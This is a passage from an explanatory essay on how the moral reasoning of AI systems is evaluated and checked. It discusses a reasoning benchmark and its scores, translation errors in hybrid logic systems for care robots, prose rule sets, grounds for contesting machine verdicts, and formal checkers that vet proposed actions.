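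This is a better standard, but someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and that set of verdicts is itself a reference answer, though a broader one. Matching verdicts also remains useful in clear cases. If a model's verdict is that a robot should ignore a drowning person, evaluators can reject the model without examining its reasons.

### Scoring the reasoning

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* describes a test of reasoning for models that help people think through moral problems. It divides moral reasoning into two steps. In the first, the model takes a value *v* and a situation *q* and derives a precept *p*, a rule for that situation. In the second, it decides whether the consequence *c* of an action satisfies the precept (1) or contradicts it (0):

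ψ(*q*, *v*) = *p*  and  E(*p*, *c*) = 1 or 0

In one example, a doctor has a terminally ill patient who wants help to die. The first step is to derive the precept that the doctor should uphold the sanctity of life from the value of sanctity. The second is to conclude that helping the patient die would contradict that precept.

The first step is abductive, meaning that the reasoner looks for something that would explain or guarantee a given fact. Here the reasoner assumes that the doctor respects sanctity and looks for conduct that would amount to doing so. Several precepts might qualify. Someone could argue, for instance, that respecting a life includes not prolonging its suffering. The second step is deductive, because the verdict follows from the precept. A theorem prover could check this second step, but the serious moral disagreement is about the first.

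The researchers used GPT-4o models to generate scenarios, precepts and lines of reasoning, and human judges rated the reasoning. They then tested 18 open models in two ways. Each model had to judge existing reasoning, which they compared with the human ratings, and to write its own, which a trained classifier marked as good or bad. The overall score has a maximum of 100. Here are the two best models, the largest Llama model and the worst:

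| Model | Judging step 1 | Judging step 2 | Writing step 1 | Writing step 2 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 39% | 71% | 70% | 97% | 62.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38% | 67% | 80% | 98% | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28% | 69% | 47% | 90% | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27% | 49% | 40% | 25% | 24.5 |

The researchers conclude that models find abductive reasoning harder. The judging scores exaggerate the difference, because the first step had five possible ratings and the second had only two. The writing scores are a fairer comparison, and 17 of the 18 models also did worse on the first step there.

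However, the classifier agreed with the human judges on only about 75% of its test cases, so a score of 98% doesn't mean that 98% of the reasoning was good. The test also left out closed models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Current systems are far more capable than any of the 18 models tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now.

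### Translating words into logic

Some researchers evaluate reasoning by translating a model's text into logic and checking each step. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* avoids this method because the method works only if every premise and conclusion corresponds to a definite formula, which is hard to ensure in moral reasoning.

This is also the main difficulty for a hybrid system, in which a language model translates a rule or a situation into logic and a solver derives the verdict. Suppose a hospital tells its care robot, "Inform the nurse if a patient refuses an antibiotic or heart medicine twice." A language model could translate this in two ways:

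```
Translation A:  tell_nurse :- refused_antibiotic_twice.
                tell_nurse :- refused_heart_medicine_twice.

Translation B:  tell_nurse :- refused_antibiotic.
                tell_nurse :- refused_heart_medicine_twice.
```

If a patient refuses an antibiotic for the first time, the robot tells the nurse under B but not under A. The solver works correctly in both cases, and its proof would not reveal an error in the translation.

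A solver can help catch such errors by searching for a situation in which the two translations lead to different verdicts. The hospital can then say which verdict it meant. But this search finds nothing if the language model makes the same mistake in both translations. A person could also read an ordinary-language version of the formula, but might still miss its consequences, as the designers of the smart home did even though they understood every line of their model.

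Translating the situation can be harder than translating the rule. Suppose the patient says, "Not now, I've only just eaten." The language model has to classify this as a refusal or a request to wait. The robot may call the nurse if the model enters a refusal, but will come back in an hour if it enters a request to wait. So part of the moral judgment happens before the solver starts, in a step that nobody has proved correct.

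### Rules that stay in prose

A developer can also leave the rules in ordinary language and train a model to follow them. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave.

Prose instructions have a big advantage in situations the designers didn't foresee. A language model given a general instruction to be considerate could work out that it shouldn't name a patient's HIV medication in front of her neighbour, even though no rule mentions visitors.

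But a program can't check that the verdict follows from the prose. If a patient refuses her heart medicine, an instruction to respect people's choices may conflict with an instruction to prevent harm. The model has to weigh the two, and it might weigh them differently when someone words the same case differently. Snoswell and colleagues call the results of existing consistency studies discouraging. With a formal model, the same facts and rules always lead to the same result, which a designer can work out in advance.

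### Verdicts that people can contest

Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, lists five grounds on which people might challenge a machine's moral decision. Suppose a care robot accepted a refusal and the patient became seriously ill. Her family could make any of these complaints:

| Ground | Possible complaint |
|---|---|
| Ethical | The robot ranked her refusal above her life |
| Epistemological | It relied on an out-of-date prescription list |
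| Explainable | It gave no reason that the family could understand |
| Empirical | Its facts and rules were right, but its message never reached the nurse |
| Evaluative | Nobody could overrule it |

A formal model helps most with the first two. The proof contains every rule and fact that led to the verdict, so the family can identify the one they dispute, and the hospital can change it and see whether the verdict changes. An agent that reasons from explicit rules is not a black box, though Aijaz assumes that artificial moral agents are. The family may still understand little of the proof, so somebody has to explain it in ordinary language.

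A language model can give its reasons in ordinary language, but those reasons may not have produced its verdict. None of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey investigated whether they did. If the family shows that a stated reason was mistaken, they can't be sure that correcting it would change what the model does next time.

Still, the case against relying on formal models is strong. People have to write the rules, choose the vocabulary and supply the facts, and the aircraft and smart home cases show how easily experts get one of these wrong. Most working examples are small, while language models already deal with questions that nobody has formalised. A proof also can't resolve disagreements about moral theory.

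A more limited role avoids some of these problems. In LogiKEy's design, an AI system of any kind, such as a language model, proposes an action, and a separate formal reasoner checks it against explicit rules before the system acts. The check is only as good as its rules and facts, so it suits rules whose conditions a machine can observe reliably, such as a rule against dispensing more than the prescribed dose. It would be much less useful for deciding how to talk to a frightened patient.

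Keeping some rules formal also lets people object to a system earlier. Aijaz points out that they usually do so only after its release, when it may already have made millions of decisions. Before the robot enters the ward, patients and nurses could say what it must do in a fire, and engineers could check whether it would do so in every situation the model can describe.
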